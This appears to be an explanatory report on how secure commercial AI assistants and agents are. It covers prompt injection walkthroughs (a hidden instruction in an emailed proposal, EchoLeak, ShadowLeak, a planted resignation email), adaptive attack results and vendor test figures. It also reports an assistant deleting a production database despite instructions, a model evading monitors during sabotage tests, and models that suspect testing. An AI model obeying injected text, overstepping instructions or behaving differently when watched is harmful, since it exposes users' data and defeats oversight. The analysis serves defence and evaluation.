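# The security of commercial AI tools: providers' claims, the evidence and the outlook

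## What it means for an AI product to be secure

AI assistants, coding agents and AI browsers are commercial programs built on a large language model, a system that takes in text and produces more text. A couple of years ago most of them only answered questions, but current ones read users' mail, edit files, run commands and fill in web forms. Their security is now disputed. The companies that sell them publish test results and describe their safeguards, while security researchers and some government agencies say that anyone who tries hard enough can get past those safeguards. The two sides often mean different things by "secure" and are not always discussing the same part of the product.

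### The parts of an AI product

A language model on its own can only produce text. The provider (the company that sells or hosts the product) turns that text into actions by surrounding the model with ordinary software, called the harness. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how this works. The harness sends the user's request to the model along with a list of tools and a description of each. If a tool would help, the model outputs specially structured text that names it. The harness recognises this text, runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, often without telling the user. This loop repeats until the model outputs an ordinary answer. In Rescorla's example, a user wants a meeting with two colleagues, so one tool checks when they are free and another sends the invitation. A product that acts through tools in this way is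 called an agent.

An AI product consists of a model, its harness, and any data, accounts and tools the customer connects. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides it slightly differently, separating the tools from the environment, which is where the agent runs and the files and networks it can reach.

Each part can fail while the others work. The model fails when it acts on text that it should have treated only as information. The harness can fail even when the model makes no error. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, outsiders reported between mid-2025 and January 2026 that the coding agent Claude Code could run commands from a downloaded project's settings file before asking the user whether to trust the folder. A connection can fail even when the model and harness work as designed. For example, a connector to the code-hosting service GitHub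 may pass every malware check and still deliver a file in which a stranger has planted instructions. A good test result for the model therefore does not show that the whole product is secure.

### Security, reliability and safety rules

Security here means resistance to an adversary who wants the product to do harm and adapts to obstacles. Reliability concerns the errors that an agent makes when nobody is attacking it. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that engineers can estimate accidents from past data because accidents keep roughly the same frequency. The frequency of attacks changes as attackers adapt. If a fault occurs by chance once in a million uses, a firm that processes a million documents a year should expect about one failure a year, which is a minor nuisance. But an attacker who knows which document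 triggers the fault can send that document every time.

Reliability failures can look like attacks. In 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* relays the case from a report by OWASP, a non-profit body that catalogues software risks. Nobody had attacked the assistant. It could delete the database because it had permission to, and an intruder who gained control of it would have had the same permission. Limiting an agent's permissions therefore guards against both reliability failures and attacks.

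Safety rules, which govern what a model refuses to produce, such as instructions for making a weapon, are also separate from security. A model may follow all of these rules and still forward a user's mail to a stranger, because the rules cover only content. Writers use the two terms loosely. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "safety" for unintentional failures and "security" for deliberate attacks. Other writers count refusals under safety too, and Rescorla grants that the line blurs when an ordinary user rewords a harmless request that the model has wrongly refused. In practice, what matters is which threat a given test was designed to address. Qi and colleagues observe that training which attackers can easily get around can still reduce accidental harm considerably, so a provider may report real progress on accidents but little against adversaries.

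### A mailbox, a document and a hidden instruction

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant access to an employee's mailbox, with permission to search, read and send.

1. An attacker emails the employee a business proposal. The document contains a passage meant for AI assistants, in a form that a human reader will not notice.
2. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the proposal. The harness passes the request to the model with the list of mailbox tools.
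3. The model outputs a call for the document. The harness opens it and adds the whole text, hidden passage included, to the text from which the model works.
4. The model treats the hidden passage as an instruction. Its next output is a call to search the mailbox for confidential messages, and the harness runs the search.
5. The model outputs a call to send the results to an outside address. The harness sends them.
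6. The employee receives a decent summary of the proposal and has no reason to suspect anything.

In a prompt injection, a third party, neither the user nor the provider, supplies text that the model takes as an instruction. In the indirect form, the text arrives in content that the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, placed there for a recruiter's scoring system to read. The attack works because the model receives the request and the document as one run of text, with no enforced boundary between them. In the rarer direct form, the attacker's text comes in through the user. During an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made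 prompt and asked for help running it. Among its routine steps was one that sent login credentials to an outside server. Filters that look for departures from what the user wants could not detect the attack, because the user had entered the request.

Real products have had flaws much like the one in the mailbox example. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and mail, that allowed a single email from an outsider to extract internal data without the recipient clicking anything. Researchers at Aim Labs reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it before any known use against customers. Attackers are also trying the general method. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people.

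A defence could act at several points on the path from document to outgoing message. Before the model receives the document, the harness can run it through a guardrail, a filter that looks for injected instructions. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Providers can also train the model to give less weight to instructions inside documents, and the harness can mark outside text as data. These last two measures make step 4 less likely but don't rule it out.

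The harness can set firmer limits at the point where the model's output would become an action. It could disable the search and send tools whenever a stranger's document is open. David C takes up the principle that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. The harness could also ask the employee to approve each outgoing message, but this depends on the employee reading the request. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Alternatively, the harness could block anything from being sent outside the company, which would stop step 5 regardless of the model's output.

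The last measure is monitoring, which offers less protection than it seems to. An attacker will probably need several tries, and David C recommends logging enough to notice the failed ones. But Anthropic's engineers remark that a successful attack appears in the log only as an authorised action. The company using the tool may not even have that log. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while it was connected to a Gmail account. The data left from the provider's servers, so the customer's own monitoring software could miss the theft.

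### The lethal trifecta and the blast radius

The assistant in the example was vulnerable to data theft because it had access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Access to a mailbox that can send email supplies the whole trifecta, because anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model. Removing the send tool may not prevent theft, because the stolen data can also leave in the web address of an image the product loads or a link the user clicks. Willison notes that providers have usually fixed reported flaws of this kind quickly, mostly by blocking one of these ways of sending data out.

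The trifecta is a test for data theft, but some attacks do damage without sending data out. The Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email assistant that reads a PDF with hidden instructions and deletes the user's messages. The hidden text in the job applicant's CV doesn't need any private data, because it only has to influence the tool's assessment of the applicant.

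The wider measure is the blast radius, which is everything a hijacked agent could read, change or send. According to David C, the worst case is that an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. If the agent can read a mailbox, the attacker could also get into the user's other accounts, because many services send password-reset links by email. Rescorla recommends that designers treat the model itself as hostile and ask what it could do with its permissions.

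Anthropic's engineers split risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. They write that better models and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain access to more systems. In the simplest case, the expected loss is the likelihood multiplied by the damage. If a new model cuts the chance of a successful prompt injection to a tenth, and the customer responds by connecting systems worth ten times as much, the expected loss stays the same.

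### How a jailbreak differs

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model breaks its provider's rules, for example by giving weapon instructions it would normally refuse to give. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, which defeat the model designer's intent, from prompt injections, which defeat the user's. Jailbreaks mostly concern content that could harm the public, whereas an injection harms a particular user by leaking their data or changing their files.

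Willison (2024) had already objected to using the two terms interchangeably, because a developer who thinks prompt injection means tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing will regard it as the provider's problem and connect the mailbox anyway. The confusion also leads people to misread test results, since a model's record of refusing dangerous requests is very weak evidence of what it will do with the proposal in the employee's inbox.

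### Static and adaptive attacks

Testers usually report an attack success rate. This may be the share of single attempts that worked, or the share of test scenarios in which at least one of many attempts worked, and the figure means little without knowing which. On the same benchmark, Anthropic reports a rate of about 0.1% for single attempts against its model Claude Opus 4.7 and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

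The kind of attacker matters as much. A static attack is a fixed text, written before the defence under test existed or without regard to it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries something against the defended system, looks at the result, revises and tries again. Nasr and colleagues argue that only tests against the strongest adaptive attackers can show whether a defence is robust, since real attackers see the defence before they attack. They tested twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and their adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve. Static tests have also lost much of their use. According to Kurakin and colleagues, static attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025, so near-perfect resistance to them no longer distinguishes a provider from its competitors.

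### Three readings of one claim

People use the sentence "AI is not secure, whatever providers say" to make at least three different claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Calling AI products insecure can mean that no AI product withstands a determined attacker. No number of broken products quite proves this, because the claim covers every product. A theoretical argument that the weakness cannot be removed would be strong evidence for it, as would a long run of adaptive attacks that always succeed in the end. A product that kept its data safe against well-funded attackers, while still doing useful work with outside documents, would be evidence against it. Providers concede part of the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees against the attack "challenging". Kurakin and colleagues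 broke Gemini models that had done very well in public contests, but with the protections outside the model switched off, so their result is strong evidence about the models and weaker evidence about Google's products. The resources an attack requires also matter, because ordinary software falls to attackers with enough time and money too. An attack that takes a day of rented computing is more worrying than one that only an intelligence service could mount.

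Others mean that a provider's word is not sufficient evidence of security, which could be true even if the product is secure. The relevant evidence is how often outside testers, free to adapt their attacks, have confirmed or overturned a provider's figures. The twelve broken defences are a warning, although their near-zero figures came from research papers rather than product announcements. Anthropic writes that companies each test their own systems by their own methods and that "none are independently verified". This admission carries some weight because it is unlikely to help its sales.

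The remaining claim is that products are insecure as customers configure them. Willison worries that users who combine tools from different sources can assemble the lethal trifecta themselves, and that no single provider can stop them. Anthropic says that its safeguards are not a guarantee and asks customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they provide. Surveys of customers' actual settings would help test this claim, as would investigations that trace a breach to an unnecessary permission. The 93% approval rate is only suggestive, because most of the requests that users approved may have been harmless. A better test would run the same attack against a product with its default settings and against the same product as a typical customer has set it up. If the attack works on the default settings, the customer's choices are not the main problem.

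## What providers say about their security, and how to read it

Most of what a customer can learn about an AI product's security comes from documents that its provider wrote or paid for, mainly launch pages, test reports, auditors' certificates, bug bounty rules and the contract. A provider can be honest in all of them and still leave the customer with a mistaken idea of how well the product would resist an attack.

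### Promises on product pages

Launch pages are marketing, and their security wording often concerns something other than the customer's own data. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as having "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse". Those safeguards address misuse by customers, not prompt injection, and a quick reader could easily miss the difference.

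Some security claims are relevant but hard to check. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and says that the safeguards are just as robust. Customers will notice the drop in blocked requests, but to check that the safeguards are as robust, they would need to know how often the same attacks succeed against each version.

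Superlatives are common too. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) calls Gemini 2.5 the company's "most secure model family to date". Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes nearly the same claim about GPT-6 Astra. Each company is comparing a new model with its own earlier ones. The claims may well be true, but a company's most secure model so far can still fail too often for a customer's intended use.

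Pages that explain a mechanism are more useful. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes several layers of protection around the company's agent. Tasks run inside an isolated virtual machine. Classifiers scan web pages, emails and files before the model plans its next step, and another agent reviews proposed actions and is meant to ask the user before any high-impact action goes ahead. Fixed rules outside the model also restrict which web addresses the agent can open or pass information to. Google uses these rules because "no detector catches every injection attempt". This gives customers a reason to rely more on the fixed rules than on the detectors, and outsiders can test a fixed rule far more easily than a claim of robustness. Gavish (2026), writing for Google in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also acknowledges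 that this is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

### Injection figures in system cards

Providers publish most of their security figures in system cards, the documents that report their tests of a model. The provider chooses the tests, runs many of them itself and decides what to publish.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports two very different figures for indirect prompt injection. The first comes from tests with GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. The share of queries on which the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell roughly eighteenfold. But OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so the figure may partly reflect how well Astra learned to resist that particular attacker. In its fixed set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI addressed this problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but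 it describes no such precaution for the injection figure.

The second figure comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests and builds automated attack tools. It used 1,810 attacks from its contests, covering coding, computer use and other tools. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios with Astra, compared with 27.0% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks date from contests held up to April 2026, so they were static attacks, not adapted to Astra, and an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

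The 99.79% and 8.5% figures describe the same model. A reader who saw only the first would think the problem nearly gone, while the second would worry most security departments. The two figures involve different attackers, and the first is an average over single queries, while the second allows 15 tries.

OpenAI also retired two older injection tests because recent models had "saturated" them, meaning that they scored close to the maximum. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on the test of connectors but only 0.910 on the test of search and function calling. If those scores are right, the second test could still distinguish between models one generation earlier. Dropping a test that every model passes is reasonable, but retiring this one removes a comparison that customers would have wanted. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection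 Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also noted that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they arrived through tools.

The Astra card also describes tests in simulated office software, where the model faced ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The data exfiltration rate was 4.5% with the default policy on when to ask the user for confirmation and 4.3% without it, so the policy made no real difference to leaks. It did reduce the rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%. OpenAI made these tasks hard on purpose, and the rates aren't estimates for normal use. They concern reliability more than security, but they suggest that an agent with access to a mailbox can leak data even when no attacker is involved.

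Anthropic's figures are lower. Schneier (2026) quotes the main passage from the Opus 5 system card in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. For Muse Spark, the best model from another company, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5%. In the summary of its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic adds that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

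Opus 5 also had an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a very good result, but the number of scenarios is small. Even if they were a random sample of everything the browser agent might encounter, a true failure rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. The sample wasn't random, because testers chose the scenarios, and attackers will look for whatever the testers left out.

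Attack success rates also depend on whether the tester switched on the product's other defences. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A developer who builds a different harness around the same model may not get those safeguards. The kind of task matters just as much, so an average across tasks can hide large differences. For the older Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning.

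Google's latest figure is the hardest to interpret. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has long chapters on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. For prompt injection, Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* relays Google's result that Argon follows hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases, but doesn't give the number of attempts. If that is the rate for a single attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 10% of the time, which is slightly worse than Astra's result. If it already allows for many attempts, it is excellent. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, calls the model's injection resistance "world class" but complains that Google's report often gives scores with no way to tell what they mean. thezvi also accuses Google of switching its comparison between two older Gemini models so that Argon always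 comes out ahead.

Buyers also cannot safely rank products by comparing different companies' cards. On a Gray Swan benchmark where lower scores are better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% within 15 attempts in the Opus 5 card and 27.0% in OpenAI's own. The attacks or settings may have differed. That seven-point gap is slightly larger than the one between Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0%. Opus 5 is probably still harder to hijack than Astra, because their scores differ by a factor of more than four, while Sol's two scores differ by a factor of 1.35. But a fair comparison would require one tester to run the same attacks on both.

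### What one rate means over many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a low rate for a single attempt may be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

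1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.5%, the formula gives about a 39% chance of at least one success over 100 attempts and 92% over 500. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. The formula supports this, since a 1% rate per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 attempts.

However, real attempts are not independent, and the published results show that the formula can be far off. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Schneier and VentureBeat.

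| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Testers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's prediction is too high in every row, most likely because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, an attack might always work in one of 200 scenarios and never in the other 199. The average success rate would then be 0.5% after one attempt and still 0.5% after 500. Repeating nearly the same text also adds little, because text that failed once will probably fail again. The low average is less reassuring for a customer whose own setup is the weak scenario, where the first attempt succeeds.

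The formula gives too low a figure, however, when an attacker learns from each failure and so has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. The error is larger if the starting value of p came from static attacks, as the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest. A provider that notices repeated failures and blocks the sender can lower the chance again, but only if it can recognise that the attempts come from one person.

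Attackers can also spread their attempts over many users. If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 users and each has a 0.5% chance of falling victim, the expected number of victims is 50, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But because those users run the same model, the email might fail against nearly all of them, or its wording might work on thousands. An average rate of 0.5% is compatible with either outcome. For a provider with many customers, the bad case would be a large incident in which many of them are compromised at once.

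### OpenAI's automated attacker and the comparison with scams

In December 2025 OpenAI updated the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser after finding a new class of prompt injections against it. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI conceded that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but argued that finding and fixing attacks quickly can still lower the real risk.

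OpenAI finds the attacks with another language model, which it trains by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for success over many trials. The attacker model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and can repeat this several times before settling on a final attack. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent to resist the attacks that worked, and uses the same records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

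In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its hidden instructions and sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf. OpenAI says its attacker can steer the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps and found strategies that appeared in neither the company's human tests nor outside reports.

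This programme is serious because OpenAI's attacker has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders don't, and improves as OpenAI's models do. If it finds most attacks before criminals do, the remaining ones will be harder to find. But the post doesn't give attack success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't check the size of the improvement. According to The Decoder, the updated agent detects the resignation email and asks the user what to do. This confirms a fix for one attack, but the harder test is an attack that OpenAI's own attacker hasn't found.

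The Decoder objects to comparing prompt injection with scams. People can learn to be more careful about scams, which exploit inattention and trust, but prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in language models that only OpenAI could fix in its product. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least makes it seem acceptable for agents to be fooled because people are.

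The comparison is reasonable as a forecast, because in both cases attackers adapt and nobody expects to stop them completely. But it is a poor guide to who should do the defending. In the post, OpenAI takes on most of that work but also advises users to stay logged out of sites where they can, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. Checking is the weakest of these protections, given how readily Claude Code users approved Anthropic's permission prompts. Models also differ from people in that the same text may hijack every copy, and the provider can repair every copy at once.

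In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) reports a related complaint from Charlie Eriksen, an outside researcher at Aikido Security, that automated testing can catch obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic". He wants clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI's programme may still be worthwhile, but his criticism means that a long list of repaired attacks is weak evidence that the next attack will fail.

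### What a certificate covers

Providers also point to certificates, which have the advantage of involving an outside auditor. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American professional body for accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditors also check samples of evidence that the controls worked over several months. They may test, for example, whether the company closed departing employees' accounts on time or reviewed code changes before release.

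ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Auditors check that a company assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It covers how a company assigns responsibilities, assesses an AI system's effects and manages the system from design to retirement.

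All three are useful evidence about the provider as an organisation. A customer who worries that an employee of the provider might read stored conversations, or that an intruder might copy them from a poorly guarded server, has reason to prefer a certified provider. But none of the three sets a maximum attack success rate or requires the auditor to try a prompt injection. In the example of the mailbox and the hidden instruction, the assistant could send the confidential messages to a stranger even if every control worked as the auditor found it, with valid access, an encrypted connection and a complete log.

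The company also chooses which of its services to have examined. A certificate that covers a provider's API may not cover the browser it launched last month, so customers should read the statement of scope before relying on the certificate.

### Bug bounties and their exclusions

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws privately. The payment matters because the same finding might be valuable to a criminal. The rules list which findings qualify, and prompt injection is hard to fit into them. A conventional flaw usually works every time on an unpatched system, while an injection may work once in fifty tries and stop working after the next model update. Providers have an understandable reason to reject reports that they can't reproduce or that show only a model producing something silly.

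A narrow definition can also leave a real weakness unfixed. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) describes a researcher's report that emails and calendar invitations could carry hidden text which Gemini would read when asked to summarise them. Google classed this as social engineering, which means tricking people, and declined to fix it. This is a concrete example of The Decoder's worry. The label makes the user responsible, but the user never sees the hidden text, and it is hard to know what they could have done about it.

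Exclusions also affect the record a provider can show. A flaw outside the rules earns no payment and may never be counted as a reported vulnerability. A company could then truthfully say it had fixed every qualifying report while a well-known attack still worked. Anyone citing a bounty as evidence should therefore check whether it covers the harm in question, such as data leaving a connected mailbox, and whether it covers the whole product or only the software around the model.

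Some bounties directly target prompt injection. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a public Gray Swan bounty for indirect prompt injection among the outside tests of its open-weight model, Beam, before release.

### Who bears the loss

Software contracts commonly supply a product "as is" and cap the provider's liability, often at about the previous year's fees. If a firm pays $40,000 a year for an agent and a prompt injection leaks client files, causing a $3 million loss, the firm could recover at most about $40,000 under such a cap. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, and consumer law in many countries limits how much liability a company can exclude. A buyer should also check which claims the provider agrees to cover, in clauses called indemnities, because a promise to cover copyright claims does not help after a data theft.

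Confirmation requests offer some technical protection, but they may also shift losses to the customer. If a hijacked agent asks to send an email and the user clicks "approve", the provider can argue that the user authorised it.

Sellers of ordinary software also cap their liability at low amounts, so a low cap doesn't show that a provider thinks its product is insecure. An offer to pay for losses from prompt injection would be much better evidence of confidence than any superlative on a launch page, because the provider would lose money if it were wrong.

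### What counts in the providers' favour

Providers publish a good deal that doesn't flatter them. OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. Anthropic published the 31.5% rate for its unprotected browser agent and got a critical headline that a competitor would have avoided by measuring nothing. VentureBeat contrasts Anthropic's breakdown with OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, which covered only known attacks on connectors. Buyers shouldn't penalize a company for giving more detail, and they should probably treat a missing figure as worse news than a mediocre one.

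Providers also let outsiders test their products. OpenAI published an account of work by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose testers found conventional software flaws in one of its agents. The testers at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the whole chain worked about half the time. It let them reach the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI told its customers about this result, although it reflected badly on the product. The testers found it by testing the software and the model together, so it would not appear in a card that reports only on the model.

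Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute and two other outside organisations tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic also disclosed that this model and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will produce overly favourable results for outside testers as well as for Anthropic.

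## Whether prompt injection can be removed in principle

Every figure in a system card comes from a finite number of attempts, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the next attack will fail. Several computer scientists have argued that further training can't rule out a successful attack, because the weakness comes from how language models take in text. OpenAI's concession that prompt injection may never be fully solved is consistent with their argument. If the scientists are right, customers have little reason to wait for a model that is safe to connect to everything, and any guarantee has to come from a part of the product other than the model.

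### The structural argument

The argument has three premises.

1. A language model reads the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request and any retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model learns in training to respect the markers between these parts, but nothing enforces them.
3. Training uses a finite number of examples, while an attacker can reword, translate or encode an instruction in endlessly many ways.

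Nobody can therefore guarantee that untrusted text will never act as an instruction. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) formalize this as a theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They argue that no mechanism inside a model of the usual design can guarantee that the model's decisions, such as whether to allow a tool call, depend on the meaning of untrusted text and never on its encoding.

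Current commercial models do, as far as outsiders can tell, read everything as one sequence. The same word enters the model as the same list of numbers whether the user or a stranger wrote it. But the model then processes each word in its context, and its internal record of the word may come to carry some trace of the source. Pant and colleagues use a standard formula for how well anyone could recover that trace. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even an ideal detector errs at a rate of

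½(1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of text are. It is 0 when they are distributed identically and 1 when they never overlap. A TV of 0.98 gives an error rate of 1%, and only a TV of 1 gives no errors. However, the theorem assumes that the representations overlap for words in context and doesn't prove it. The supporting measurements compare system prompts with users' chat messages, which differ in content as well as source, so they don't settle whether the assumption holds.

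A designer could also build a model for which the premise is false. Pant and colleagues mention ASIDE, a research design that gives data tokens a different internal form from instruction tokens, and they accept that their theorem does not apply to it. They seem to concede too much, because a model could track exactly which words came from a third party and still act on them.

Experiments provide good evidence that the markers are weak. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify, from a model's internal state, which marker enclosed a piece of text. They trained it on identical text inside different markers, so it could learn only the marker's effect. When they marked text that sounded like a user as the output of a tool, the classifier still mostly identified it as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak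 data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. A provider can stop outsiders from forging the markers, but these results suggest that an attacker can often succeed just by writing text that sounds like a user.

This finding applies to particular models, and better training might strengthen the markers. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) considers the worst case, in which the attacker chooses how the model interprets marked text, and proves that no way of marking text would then help. Attackers don't have that much control over real models, so the proof doesn't show that marking is useless, but marking does depend on the model interpreting the marked text as intended.

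The weakest step in Pant and colleagues' argument is the one from finite training to failure. They conclude that the property they want fails for some wording outside the training examples, but they show only that nothing ensures it will hold there. Models often handle inputs that were not in their training data, so one could happen to resist every possible injection even if nobody could prove it. In their own small trial, two models refused all five kinds of attack, and only the length and wording of the replies changed.

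Even if successful attacks always exist, they may be hard to find, and the structural argument doesn't establish how hard. Some key will always open an encrypted file, but a 128-bit key is still good protection because an attacker would have to search about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. Decades of failed attacks give cryptographers reason to think their search is hard. Nobody has comparable evidence for language models, and adaptive attacks broke most of twelve published defences, which is evidence that successful attacks on these models are not hard to find.

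*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) presents a proof that a defence that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. At least one prompt exactly on the border between safe and unsafe must then pass through unchanged. The result is narrow because it concerns borderline cases and doesn't cover products that may refuse a prompt outright, as guardrails commonly do.

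### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers have largely solved a similar problem with databases. A website that looks up customers by name may build its database command by joining a fixed piece of SQL, the language most databases use, to whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change the command, and perhaps read or alter the whole database.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the database a command with a gap for the user's input, such as a name to search for. The database works out the structure of the command without looking at the input, then treats the input only as a value, whatever characters it contains. This works however an attack is worded, because the programmer doesn't have to recognise it.

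In his article for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the similarity between prompt injection and SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect the same kind of fix. A database treats instructions and data as different things, but a language model only predicts the next token. A developer can put a document into a labelled section of the prompt, which looks much like a parameterised query, but the label is just more text for the model to read. He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that SQL injection can be mitigated.

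Another difference is that a database doesn't have to interpret a customer's name, whereas an assistant can't summarise a proposal unless the proposal's words affect its output. If the document couldn't affect the output at all, injection would be impossible, but so would the summary.

Pant and colleagues prefer to compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data as if it were code. Engineers took roughly three decades to contain buffer overflows, partly with chips that block anything stored in memory reserved for data from running. Pant and colleagues expect prompt injection to need a similar separation in the design of models. But a chip can block data from running because running is a distinct operation. A language model uses the same calculation to read a sentence and to act on it, so it is much less clear what a designer would disable.

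SQL injection attacks first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. According to David C, it took a decade of compromises and data leaks to bring about safer defaults. He fears that AI will lead to a similar wave of breaches, without an equally good fix at the end.

### The confused deputy

David C would rather treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, in which someone with low privileges gets a program with higher privileges (the deputy) to use those privileges on their behalf. In the classic example, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a file of billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

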